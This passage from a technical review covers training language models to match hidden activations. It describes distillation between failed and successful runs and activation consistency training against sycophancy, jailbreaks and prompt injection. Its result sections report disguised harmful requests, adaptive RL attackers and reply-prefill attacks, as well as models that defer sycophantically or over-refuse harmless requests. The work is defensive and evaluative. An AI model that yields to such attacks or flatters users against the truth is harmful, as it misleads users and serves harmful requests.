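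Chen and colleagues use these pairs only to decide which failed run to send to a larger teacher model, whose next-token probabilities then train the student in the usual way. At each of the 16 points, they compute the cosine similarity between the two final-layer states and record how far it has fallen below its highest value so far. The average drop is small if the failed run diverges from the successful one but soon returns, and large if it never returns. They divide this average by the number of tokens the teacher would have to read and pick the failed run with the highest result.

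With equal teacher budgets, this beat choosing a failed run at random by 0.59 to 0.74 percentage points, averaged over six maths benchmarks. The 95% interval excluded zero for two of the three teacher–student pairs. It is less clear that the successful run must come from the same problem. Successful runs from other problems did slightly worse, but all the intervals for that comparison included zero. Chen and colleagues point out that the score doesn't locate the error. Two correct solutions that take different routes would presumably diverge as well.

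### FailPatch: pairing by similarity

FailPatch, a robotics method by Yu and colleagues, pairs states by similarity rather than timing. The robot policy π0.5 plans its movements in chunks of 50 steps. For each chunk, Yu and colleagues take the hidden states of the 50 action tokens just before the frozen matrix that turns them into movements, and average them into one vector $h$.

Yu and colleagues ran the policy until they had 50 successful and 50 failed runs of each task. GPT-5.5 then looked at images from each failed run and marked the chunk where the first visible mistake began. Its mark was within one chunk of a human's in 80% of 200 runs. GPT-5.5 also flagged successful runs with visible mistakes, such as a failed grasp followed by a retry, and the researchers excluded those runs from the targets.

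Every state from the first mistake onward counts as failing. For each failing state, the method finds the 20 nearest states from clean successful runs of the same task, after scaling all states to length 1. The coordinate-wise median of these 20 is the local prototype $s$. A failing state's target can therefore draw on any moment of any of these runs.

Eight small networks each propose a patch $\Delta h_k$ to add to the state, and a router either picks one patch or leaves the state alone. The patches learn to produce the movements in 50 recorded demonstrations per task. The failed runs teach the router when to use them, based on how much closer each patch brings the state to its prototype:

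$$\text{progress}_k = \lVert h - s\rVert - \lVert h + \Delta h_k - s\rVert, \qquad a_k = \text{progress}_k - 0.01\,\lVert\Delta h_k\rVert^2$$

If no patch has a utility $a_k$ above 0.1, the router learns to leave the state alone. Otherwise it learns to give each patch a share $q_k$ that grows with its utility. Two further terms act on the patches themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} = \sum_k q_k \max(0,\; 0.1 - \text{progress}_k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{trust}} = \sum_k q_k \lVert\Delta h_k\rVert^2$$

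The progress term penalises patches that bring the state less than 0.1 closer to the prototype. The trust term penalises large patches, which could otherwise score well by moving the state a long way. A separate "preserve" term trains the router to do nothing on states from before a mistake or from clean successful runs.

Suppose a failing state is at a distance of 0.50 from its prototype, and a patch with a squared length of 0.04 reduces that distance to 0.35. The progress is 0.15 and the utility is 0.1496, so the router learns to favour this patch. Its progress penalty is zero, and its trust penalty is 0.04 times its share. A second patch that only reduces the distance to 0.45 makes progress of 0.05, so its progress penalty is 0.05 times its share.

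With the published settings, the direct pull toward successful states is weak. The progress term has 0.002 times the weight of the main demonstration loss, compared with 0.05 for the trust term. The progress term is also zero for any state until a patch brings it more than 0.1 closer to its prototype. All patches start at zero, so these equations imply that the first useful ones must come from the demonstrations. FailPatch therefore seems to learn corrections mainly from demonstrations and to use the distance to successful states mainly to decide when to apply them.

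### How well FailPatch works

Yu and colleagues tested each version on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task.

| Version | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 49.50 |
| All weights fine-tuned on demonstrations | 52.75 |
| Patches trained on demonstrations only | 49.25 |
| Same, plus router training and progress term | 56.50 |
| Reinforcement learning with 12,800 new runs | 55.75 |
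| Full FailPatch | 60.50 |
| Full, with the single nearest state as target | 55.25 |
| Full, with one prototype for the whole task | 56.75 |

The failed runs clearly matter, since patches trained only on demonstrations didn't help, while the average rose to 53.0% with 10 failed runs per task, 58.5% with 30 and 60.5% with 50. The gains carried over to scenes with unfamiliar textures and clutter (28.0% to 37.5%) and to a physical two-armed robot (37 to 52 successes out of 90 trials).

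With 400 trials per version, the standard error of a difference is about 3.5 points if the trials are independent. The 11-point gain over the original policy is much larger than that, but the smaller leads over reinforcement learning and over a single prototype per task are less certain. The advantage of local prototypes is at least consistent with the steering results for agents, where one vector for a whole benchmark did badly.

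Yu and colleagues didn't try random targets as a control, although random directions sometimes helped in the steering experiments on robots. They also didn't separate the effect of training the router from that of the progress term, so it isn't clear whether pulling states toward the prototypes helps beyond choosing when to intervene.

### What would change for text

A robot policy gets a new view of the scene for every chunk of actions. If the gripper is slightly left of a block, states from other runs with the gripper near the block are reasonable matches, however those runs got there. A language model's state also reflects the text written so far, so its nearest neighbours might share its wording or topic instead of its stage in the solution.

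There would also be fewer states to choose from. In simulation, the robot prototypes came from 43 to 46 clean runs per task, with up to 24 chunks per run. A hard maths problem might have only one or two successful attempts. Other problems could supply more states, but those would encode different numbers.

Averaging is riskier for words than for movements. FailPatch edits the state just before the output, where averaging similar movements often gives a sensible movement. The equivalent place in a language model is the final layer, where the median of 20 states that lead to different words may not lead to any of those words. Averaging might work better at an earlier layer, but the later layers would then have to turn the change into a useful correction.

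Recovering from a mistake is also different in maths. A robot that misses a block can reach for it again, but a wrong line in a derivation stays in the context, and the model has to notice and retract it. The best matches for a failed maths run may therefore be successful runs that made a mistake and corrected it. Yu and colleagues' filter removes these runs from the pool.

### Replaying the same text through another model

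The pairing problem disappears if both activations come from the same text, as they do in *OPRD* (On-Policy Representation Distillation), where a fixed teacher reads the student's own runs. For a set of layers $S$ and a set of positions $P$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l \in S}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t \in P}\frac{1}{d}\,\Big\lVert h^{(l)}_{\text{student},t} - \mathrm{sg}\big[h^{(l)}_{\text{teacher},t}\big]\Big\rVert^2$$

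where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a hidden state. The main experiment used all 28 layers and the last 2,000 tokens of each run. The end of the run is where the two models differed most before training: the average cosine similarity of their final-layer states was 91.7% over the last 50 tokens and 95.4% over the whole run.

Most distillation compares next-token probabilities instead. The paper's main argument against this is that the output matrix discards information. Some differences between hidden states barely change the token scores, so they barely affect a loss on the outputs. Suppose the matrix scales one direction by 10 and another by 0.1. When the two models nearly agree, the output loss grows roughly with the square of the difference in scores, so a difference along the second direction contributes about 10,000 times less than an equally large difference along the first.

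This argument is weak for the last layer. Attention at later positions uses the inputs to each layer, and no layer takes the last layer's output as input, so a difference in that output can affect the text only by changing the next token's probabilities. The argument is stronger for earlier layers, where a difference can leave the next token unchanged and still affect the text a hundred tokens later.

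A second argument for comparing hidden states is that it avoids noise. The form of output matching that takes the least compute scores only the token the student sampled, which gives a noisy estimate of how far apart the two distributions are. Comparing the full distributions would also avoid this noise, but with a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens it takes a lot of memory. The experiments include output matching on the sampled token and on the student's 16 most likely tokens, but not on the full vocabulary.

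| Accuracy over 16 attempts (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 32.9 | 21.9 | 62.2 |
| Output matching, sampled token | 42.3 | 33.5 | 77.0 |
| Output matching, 16 likeliest tokens | 47.1 | 34.0 | 76.5 |
| Hidden-state matching | 49.8 | 34.6 | 79.1 |
| Teacher | 50.8 | 35.6 | 79.5 |

Hidden-state matching came closest to the teacher on all three sets of competition problems. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 0.6-point lead on AIME 2025 is weak evidence of a real difference. Training with hidden-state matching took 563 minutes, compared with about 812 for either form of output matching, because its loss doesn't require scores for the whole vocabulary.

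The teacher here was the same model as the student after further reinforcement learning, so their hidden states were already similar. The advantage disappeared when a 4-billion-parameter model taught a different, 1.7-billion-parameter model. Their states have different sizes, so the method projected both into a shared eight-dimensional space. It averaged 11.2% accuracy, below the 15.3% from output matching on the sampled token. The first experiment is the closer comparison for successful and failed runs of one model.

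In both experiments, the teacher processes every run, right or wrong, and its advantage comes from extra training, so neither experiment contrasts success with failure. *OPRD* also proposes using a copy of the student as the teacher, with a correct solution in its prompt, but doesn't test this. In the shopping example, the copy's state at "4 × 3 =" in the failed run would probably lead to 12. The student's state at the same token leads to 7, so the two states would be paired at the point where the mistake happens.

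The disadvantage is that the copy's state also reflects having seen the solution. On a hard problem, the state may encode an answer that the student cannot work out at that point, and training would push the student to produce that state anyway.

### Using other attempts, but comparing outputs

*Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* uses a better-informed copy in this way but matches next-token probabilities. The model attempts each problem eight times. When training on attempt $i$, the method gives the copy a prompt $C_i$ with two successful attempts and one failed attempt from the same group. The copy then reads attempt $i$, and the loss adds up the divergence between the two models' predictions at every token:

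$$\mathcal{L}_i = \sum_t D\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^{(i)}_{<t})\;\Big\Vert\; q(\cdot \mid x, C_i, y^{(i)}_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student's distribution, $q$ is the copy's, $x$ is the problem and $y^{(i)}_{<t}$ is the attempt up to token $t$. Nobody has to specify which steps correspond, because the copy can use attention to relate the current line to the relevant lines in the other attempts.

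On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, this brought Qwen3-8B to 61.8% accuracy, compared with 43.7% with GRPO and 49.5% with SDPO, an earlier method whose copy sees feedback such as compiler errors. In maths, Qwen3-4B scored 28.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 17.1% with GRPO, but 25.4% on AIME 2025, slightly below the 25.8% it scored with GRPO.

The choice of attempts in the copy's prompt made a large difference for Qwen3-8B:

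| Attempts in the copy's prompt | LiveCodeBench (%) | Chemistry questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 49.5 | 51.9 |
| Two successes | 55.6 | 52.6 |
| One failure | 46.7 | 35.7 |
| One success, one failure | 58.9 | 60.5 |
| Two successes, one failure | 61.8 | 74.3 |

Adding a failed attempt to one or two successes improved accuracy on both LiveCodeBench and the chemistry test. A failed attempt alone raised LiveCodeBench accuracy above the untrained model's 31.0% but lowered chemistry accuracy below that model's 43.0%. The benefit of the other attempts also depended on the teacher. When the larger Qwen3-14B taught Qwen3-4B, adding them raised LiveCodeBench accuracy only from 60.9% to 61.9%, but raised accuracy on a test of tool use from 59.6% to 66.4%.

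A hidden-state method for successful and failed runs would have to beat this baseline. The fairest test would keep the same copy and prompt and change only what the loss compares, but neither paper includes it. *OPRD*'s results suggest that hidden states could do at least as well when the two models share weights, but its teacher was not given a solution.

### When every attempt fails

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, there is no successful run to pair with a failed one. For these problems, *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses only a failed run and the known answer. It keeps the first 80% of the run and treats the input embeddings of that part, the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer, as adjustable. The model's weights stay frozen during this step.

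Let $q$ be the problem, $r$ the tokens in that first part, $E$ their adjustable embeddings, $c$ the rest of the failed run and $y^*$ the known answer. The method changes $E$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(E) = \log P(c \mid q, E) \;-\; \log P(y^* \mid q, E, \text{template}) \;-\; 0.1\,\log P(r \mid q, E)$$

The first term makes the failed ending less likely. The second makes the known answer more likely after a fixed phrase that announces the final answer. The third keeps the original tokens likely, so that the embeddings still behave like ordinary text. In each of ten steps, every embedding moves a small fraction of the way toward the real token embedding that is expected to reduce the loss most. Each embedding therefore remains a weighted average of real token embeddings.

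The model then writes a new ending from the adjusted embeddings. If the answer is right, Guo and colleagues convert each embedding back to its best-matching token and train on the resulting text.

A change to the embeddings alters the model's input, so every layer has to process it, whereas Rana's late edits could supply the answer directly. An embedding change can also be approximated in words, so ordinary training on text can use it. A change to a middle layer has no such equivalent, so training needs a loss on the activations themselves.

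The embeddings can still carry a shortcut, because the second term rewards anything in the early part of the run that makes the known answer likely, whether or not the reasoning has improved. Restricting the embeddings to averages of real tokens makes such a shortcut harder. Without this restriction, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 26.1% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 53.5% for the full method and 46.7% for the untrained model.

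Guo and colleagues recovered at least one correct ending for about 40% of these problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained only on the 6,580 problems that this model had failed in all 32 attempts. Plain GRPO reached 44.8% on the same measure with eight attempts per problem and 50.7% with 16. Revising the failed runs took 7.2 hours of training, compared with 9.6 hours for GRPO with 16 attempts. For the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the result was 65.1%, only slightly above the untrained model's 64.4%, although single-attempt accuracy rose from 18.2% to 22.6%.

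Only the final answer has to be correct. The new ending comes from the adjusted embeddings before they are converted back to tokens, so it could depend on information that the converted text no longer contains. With the published step sizes, the original token still makes up about 66% of each average after ten steps, so the conversion probably restores many of the original tokens. Guo and colleagues report that the new endings often contain phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider". Much of the training text may therefore consist of a mistaken start followed by a correction, which would teach the model to recover from errors more than to avoid them.

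## What happens when a model is trained to match its activations on a prompt it handles well?

Irpan and colleagues developed activation consistency training (ACT) to reduce two failures that depend on how a request is worded. One is sycophancy, where a model that would answer a question correctly changes its answer because the user suggested a wrong one. The other is jailbreaking, where a model complies with a disguised version of a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The model behaves well on the plain request, so its activations on that request can serve as the training target. ACT has reduced both failures, sometimes to almost nothing, but studies differ on whether it works better than training on the model's own good answers.

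### How ACT works

Irpan and colleagues pair each clean prompt with an altered one. For sycophancy, a pair might look like this:

- Clean: "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra"
- Altered: "I'd go for A, but what's your view? What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra"

Suppose the model picks B on the clean prompt and A on the altered one. Training then goes as follows:

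1. Run the original model on the clean prompt and store the residual stream after every layer.
2. Run the current model on the altered prompt.
3. Find the longest stretch of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts, which here is the whole question.
4. Change the weights to reduce the squared distance between the two sets of activations, averaged over all layers and over the tokens in that stretch.

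In symbols, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{altered}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big[h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big]\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\theta$ is the current weights, $\theta_0$ the original ones, $l$ a layer, $t$ a token in the shared ending and sg the stop-gradient.

The question has the same tokens in both prompts, so its activations can differ only because attention carries information from the user's remark to the question, or because the question starts at a later position. Training has to make attention carry less of that information. To save memory, Irpan and colleagues update only the attention weights, which also suits the task. Even with a loss of zero, the model could still use the remark, because the loss doesn't apply to the remark's own activations and the tokens of the reply can still attend to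 them.

The output-level counterpart is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method that uses the same pairs. The original model answers the clean prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer, $y$, after the altered prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_k \log P_\theta\big(y_k \mid p_{\text{altered}},\, y_{<k}\big)$$

In the example, BCT trains the model to answer B despite the user's remark, without constraining how the model computes that answer internally. ACT doesn't use answers in training. The data is otherwise the same, so comparing the two methods tests fairly directly whether matching activations has any advantage over matching outputs.

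### The patching experiment

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether perfectly matching the activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on altered prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. They stopped overwriting when the model began its reply. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the user's remark always favoured a wrong answer.

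The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time with patching at every layer, compared with 49% without patching. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%, presumably because the remark could still influence the answer through other layers. Irpan and colleagues concluded that ACT should cover all layers.

The 86% is about as high as this score can go. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of MMLU questions correctly when the prompt doesn't suggest an answer. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong options, it picks any particular wrong option 13% of the time, so it would avoid the suggested one 87% of the time.

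How surprising the near-perfect score is depends on which tokens they patched. The text describes patching every prompt token, but the diagram's caption mentions only the shared ending. If they patched every token, the model answered from a near-complete copy of what it computed on the clean prompt, so a near-perfect score is expected. If they patched only the ending, the model could still have drawn on the remark in its reply, and the result would be more informative.

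### Why training covers only the shared ending

Irpan and colleagues first tried to match activations at every token position, and the model's behaviour diverged. They don't explain why, but the problem is probably the one in the pens-and-notebooks example. The altered prompt is longer, so if every token is paired, some are paired with the wrong ones. If the prompts line up at the start, the loss pulls the activation for "I'd" toward the one for "What". The token embeddings stay fixed during training, so the attention weights would have to turn one word's activation into another's, and the model uses those same weights for every other prompt.

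Training on the shared ending was more stable, but Irpan and colleagues still gave the ACT loss a weight of 0.0001 because even small gradients from it could change the model's behaviour a lot.

The restriction leaves ACT fewer tokens to match when a jailbreak adds text after the harmful request. The shared ending can then be as short as a single end-of-prompt token. ACT still reduced jailbreaks of this kind.

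### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained the models on three question sets and tested them on a fourth, MMLU. They tried several learning rates for each method and kept the model with the best balance of resistance and accuracy on validation data.

| Model | Avoids the suggested wrong answer (%): untrained | ACT | BCT | MMLU accuracy without a suggestion (%): untrained | ACT | BCT |
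|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

The 95% intervals are about ±1 percentage point. The two methods did about equally well on the four Gemma models. ACT was slightly ahead on Gemma 2 27B, and on Gemma 2 2B it resisted suggestions better but lost 2.4 points of accuracy.

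The table doesn't show that ACT works against sycophancy on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only frontier model in the study, although both methods work on that model according to the paper's summary. ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. BCT gained 3.2 points and lost 1.2 points of accuracy.

Both methods also removed much less of the suggestion's effect than patching did. Using the same rough estimate of ordinary mistakes as before, ACT removed 40–55% of the effect on the Gemma models, and BCT removed 33–45%. Patching had removed nearly all of it in Gemma 2 2B, so the target was good, but training only moved the model part of the way there.

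ACT improved Gemma 3 27B's accuracy even though the model was trained without correct answers. Irpan and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant text may help a model focus on the relevant text, or that the training simply prepares it for multiple-choice questions.

The DPO baseline, trained on the same pairs, gave the best result on Gemma 2 2B (72.0%). But it made Gemini much more sycophantic, with the share of suggestions avoided falling from 86.0% before training to 73.0% after.

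### Results on jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues disguised harmful requests in various ways and kept only the pairs where the model refused the original request and answered the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model. They then used two test sets to measure how often disguised requests succeeded, and two others to measure how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful. The table gives the average for each pair of test sets.

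| Model | Disguised harmful requests answered (%): untrained | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered (%): untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 | 19.4 | 9.5 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 83.9 | 85.4 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 57.8 | 27.0 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 | 47.5 | 14.7 | 95.1 | 97.1 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 38.1 | 5.7 | 93.8 | 88.3 | 75.5 |

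BCT was clearly the better defence on every model. ACT did reasonably well on the Gemma 2 models, but the Gemma 3 models and Gemini still answered between 38% and 58% of the disguised requests after ACT training.

In doing this, BCT also reduced helpfulness, especially on Gemini, which went from answering 94% of the harmless requests to 76%. The harmless test sets are small (86 and 105 prompts), and their prompts are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. A separate model judged only whether each reply was a refusal, not how good it was.

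The table compares a strong intervention with a weak one, so it doesn't show that ACT is the gentler method. Some of the other BCT runs on Gemini gave smaller safety gains with less over-refusal, and ACT didn't reduce jailbreaks much on Gemini at any of the settings tried. It's unclear whether ACT would refuse fewer harmless requests than BCT at the same level of protection.

After BCT, Gemini tended to refuse directly, while after ACT it more often explained its refusal or played along with a requested role without giving the harmful information. Irpan and colleagues think BCT makes replies more uniform because it trains on specific wording.

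Training Gemini with both losses gave almost the same result as BCT alone. Disguised requests succeeded 6.6% of the time, and the model answered 75.7% of the harmless ones. The ACT loss may have had too little weight relative to the BCT loss to make any difference.

### Different changes inside the model

ACT and BCT seem to teach the model different things. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B to resist sycophancy. Training with ACT brought the activations on the two prompts closer together but hardly lowered the BCT loss. Training with BCT lowered the BCT loss, but the activations moved further apart.

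So a model can learn to give the same answer to both prompts while representing them more differently than before. This is evidence against any argument that failed runs must come to resemble successful ones internally before behaviour can improve. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to beat BCT by a wide margin, but they report that neither happened.

Gemma 2 2B avoided 60.0% of suggested answers when training updated only the second half of its layers, compared with 64.0% when training updated every layer. Its accuracy was 1.4 points higher with the partial update. This is weak evidence that the earlier layers also matter for sycophancy.

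### Matching MLP activations and attention weights

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried matching two other things a model computes at each token besides the residual stream. Both methods compare a clean and an altered prompt over their shared tokens and train only small add-on matrices in the attention layers.

MLP consistency training (MLPCT) uses the vector inside each MLP, after the MLP has expanded its input and applied its activation function but before it compresses the result and adds it to the residual stream. With $m_t^{(l)}$ for this vector on the clean prompt and $\tilde m_t^{(l)}$ on the altered one, the loss over $L$ layers and $n$ shared tokens is

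$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \cos\big(\tilde m_t^{(l)},\, m_t^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

Since the MLP weights stay frozen, the only way to reduce this loss is to change what attention passes to the MLPs.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches where the model attends. At each token, an attention head assigns weights to the current token and earlier ones, and these weights add up to 1, like probabilities. AttCT compares the weights $P$ on the clean prompt with the weights $Q$ on the altered one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

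$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where KL is the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result stays finite even if one prompt puts no weight on a token that the other attends to.

Gautam and colleagues trained five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,000 sycophancy prompts. They measured bias as the rate at which a model picks the suggested answer minus the rate at which it picks that answer without a suggestion. The table shows how much of the original bias remained and how often the models agreed with the user on a separate Anthropic benchmark, where 50% means no sycophancy.

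| Method | What it matches | Bias left, held-out questions (%) | Bias left, MMLU (%) | Agreement on Anthropic's benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| BCT | Output | 78 | 95 | 78 |
| ACT | Residual stream | 4 | 3 | 80 |
| MLPCT | MLP activations | 19 | 10 | 84 |
| AttCT | Attention weights | 2 | 9 | 84 |

On the first two tests, the three internal methods did far better than BCT, and ACT removed almost the whole effect with little or no loss of accuracy. In the earlier results, however, ACT and BCT were about equal, each removing roughly half. Training settings probably explain much of the disagreement. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and a BCT run that leaves 95% of the bias may be undertrained.

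The results in the last column are less encouraging for all four methods. Models that had almost stopped following suggested answers on multiple-choice exams still agreed with the user about 80% of the time on Anthropic's benchmark. BCT's average on that benchmark depends on a single model, Gemma 3 27B, whose agreement rate fell from 92% to 46%.

One ablation compared distance measures for MLPCT on Gemma 3 4B. The cosine loss reduced the bias by 87%, plain squared distance by 69%, and squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1 by 33%. Gautam and colleagues attribute the last result to the loss of information about magnitude, but cosine similarity discards magnitude too. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2(1 - \cos)$, twice the cosine loss, so the two should behave alike apart from their scale. The gap between their results may therefore be due more to the size of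 the gradients than to geometry.

AttCT was the only one of these methods with a clear effect on jailbreaks, and the effect varied by model. On a set of plainly harmful requests, AttCT cut the success rate of the disguised versions from 51% to 23% on Gemma 3 4B and from 49% to 24% on Gemma 3 27B, but the rate rose from 6% to 27% on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already refused nearly everything. BCT and MLPCT made little difference on average. The paper also lists average jailbreak scores for ACT, but they are identical to BCT's, and according to a note on another table, the team didn't test ACT on jailbreaks.

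### One shared direction?

The three internal methods seem to produce similar changes. Training with any of them reduced the losses of the other two, but the BCT loss again behaved differently. Gautam and colleagues also measured the average shift each method caused in Gemma 3 4B's activations on 300 sycophancy prompts. In the attention and MLP outputs at layer 13, the shifts from ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.79. BCT's shift was nearly perpendicular to theirs, and at layer 28 it pointed partly in the opposite direction.

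One experiment tested whether such a shift causes the better answers, using questions on which the untrained model followed the suggestion and the ACT-trained model answered correctly. Copying a single activation from the trained model into the untrained one, at the last prompt token after layer 26, corrected the answers to 78% of these questions. Copying from early layers had little effect.

Gautam and colleagues take this as evidence of a concentrated mechanism for resisting suggestions. Rana's experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that an activation copied from this late in the network may just contain the right answer. One could test this by copying the activation from a different question and checking whether the model still resists the suggestion.

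### Failures that a prompt-level loss can't reach

Some attacks put words at the start of the model's own reply to make it more likely to continue with a harmful answer. ACT and the related internal methods have no useful training signal against these attacks. Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so adding text after the prompt doesn't change the activations over the prompt, and the loss is zero before training starts. In tests by Gautam and colleagues, BCT, which trains on what comes next, eliminated the added effect of these attacks, but ACT and AttCT didn't help.

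ACT also failed on a problem that builds up over a long conversation. When a user rejects every answer for 20 turns, Gemma 3 27B starts to write replies that sound distressed. BCT cut the average frustration score on a set of maths puzzles from 4.50 out of 10 to 0.54, but all three internal methods made highly frustrated replies more common than in the untrained model.

Gautam and colleagues give two reasons. First, the comparison covered about 612 tokens on average, including an assistant reply and a rejection, while the clean prompt contained only the original question, so most of the tokens had no real counterpart. Second, even with a good pairing, the loss treats every coordinate of the activation the same, although only a few directions may matter for staying calm.

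A third experiment gave mixed results. After reading 32 individually harmless facts about a notorious person, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted that person's identity in 93% of replies. Training used facts about only one person, and the tests covered 24 harmful figures. ACT cut the rate to 39% and AttCT to 49%, while BCT and MLPCT cut it to zero. MLPCT also made answers worse when the model had read facts about admirable people.

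### ACT for reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, and it can run to thousands of tokens. BCT has to train on the whole chain, while ACT still needs only the prompt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared the two on five reasoning models, the largest being GPT-OSS-20B.

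Their jailbreak pairs differ from those in the first study because the altered prompt completely rewords the harmful request. The two prompts share only about six tokens at the end, which are formatting tokens that close the user's message and open the model's turn. To match the clean activations, the model has to process the rewording until it reaches the same state as for the plain request, rather than just ignore an added phrase.

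Training used only about 100 pairs per model, and each pair included a rewording that had made the untrained model comply. Shah and colleagues added 100 harmless prompts on which the model had to keep its original activations, so that it wouldn't start refusing everything.

ACT kept the success rate of a fixed set of disguised requests at or below 4% on four of the five models. BCT also did well, with no successful attacks on two models. The difference between the methods was larger when a second model learned, through reinforcement learning, to attack each defended model. This attacker succeeded almost every time against the undefended models. Its success rate fell to near zero on three of the five models trained with ACT, while BCT protected models less reliably.

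Both methods also worked against many prompt injections, in which a document or other data contains instructions that the user didn't give:

- With fixed attacks, success rates were near zero for both methods on three models. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did much better than ACT on one benchmark, with 4.4% of attacks succeeding compared with 29.6%.
- With an attacker trained against each model, the order on GPT-OSS-20B reversed, to 57.4% for BCT and 37.0% for ACT. ACT also did better on three of the other models, but on one of them, a Gemma 4 model, neither defence really held. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT was more robust but lost much of its accuracy on the original tasks.

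General accuracy stayed within a few points of the untrained models after jailbreak training, with ACT slightly below BCT.

These results reverse the earlier ranking on jailbreaks even though the shared ending is very short, so a short ending can't be the whole reason ACT did worse on Gemma 3 and Gemini. The studies differ in their models, pairs and harmless training examples, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. Long chains of thought may be one factor, because they make BCT's task harder.

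Shah and colleagues found support for this when they replaced each trained model's chain of thought with reasoning from the untrained model that led toward compliance. BCT-trained models often complied, while ACT-trained models tended to refuse anyway. Apparently, BCT had made refusal depend on the reasoning that normally comes before it, whereas ACT had established refusal before the reasoning began.

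Shah and colleagues then averaged the difference between the ACT-trained and untrained models' activations at the shared tokens. In Qwen3-8B, adding this average difference to the untrained model's activations made it refuse disguised requests, and subtracting it from the trained model's made it comply. At the highest strength, the two models nearly swapped behaviour. Moderate strengths barely affected responses to harmless requests, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them.

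A single direction works across many requests, which suggests that ACT mainly learned a general signal to refuse. The clean activations in training must also encode what each request was about, but they all share the signal that the model is going to refuse. In steering, averaging over successful runs produces the same kind of signal, and Shah and colleagues point out that adding the direction without any training might itself be a defence. A shared signal would be much less useful for maths problems, because the right continuation differs every time.

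### How close is this to aligning successful and failed runs?

ACT treats the model's run on the clean prompt as the success without grading it, so its training data is easy to produce but some of its targets are bad. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of MMLU questions wrong when the prompt doesn't suggest an answer, and on questions like those ACT trains it to keep its wrong answer. If the model's behaviour on the clean prompt is harmful, consistency training can reinforce it.

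The jailbreak experiments come closer than the sycophancy ones to aligning activations across successful and failed runs. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs with one refusal and one harmful reply, and Shah and colleagues chose rewordings that had worked. Both therefore used behaviour to identify successes and failures, although the loss itself doesn't include grades.

ACT still needs two different prompts. Two attempts sampled from the *same* prompt have identical activations over that prompt, so the ACT loss between them is zero. The difference between a correct and an incorrect solution appears only after the model starts writing, as with the attacks that begin the model's reply. Applying ACT to what the model writes would bring back the problem of pairing the steps of two solutions. Rate matching, a reinforcement learning method, relaxes the need for exact pairs of prompts, but it doesn't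 provide a way to pair those steps.

ACT shows that gradient descent can find weights that move activations toward a chosen target, a question steering left open. This can improve behaviour, usually without much loss of general ability. The evidence covers prompts where the model already knows what to do but something in the wording interferes. The closest test to a long failed run is the 20-turn conversation, where the internal methods made matters worse.

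### What automated researchers chose

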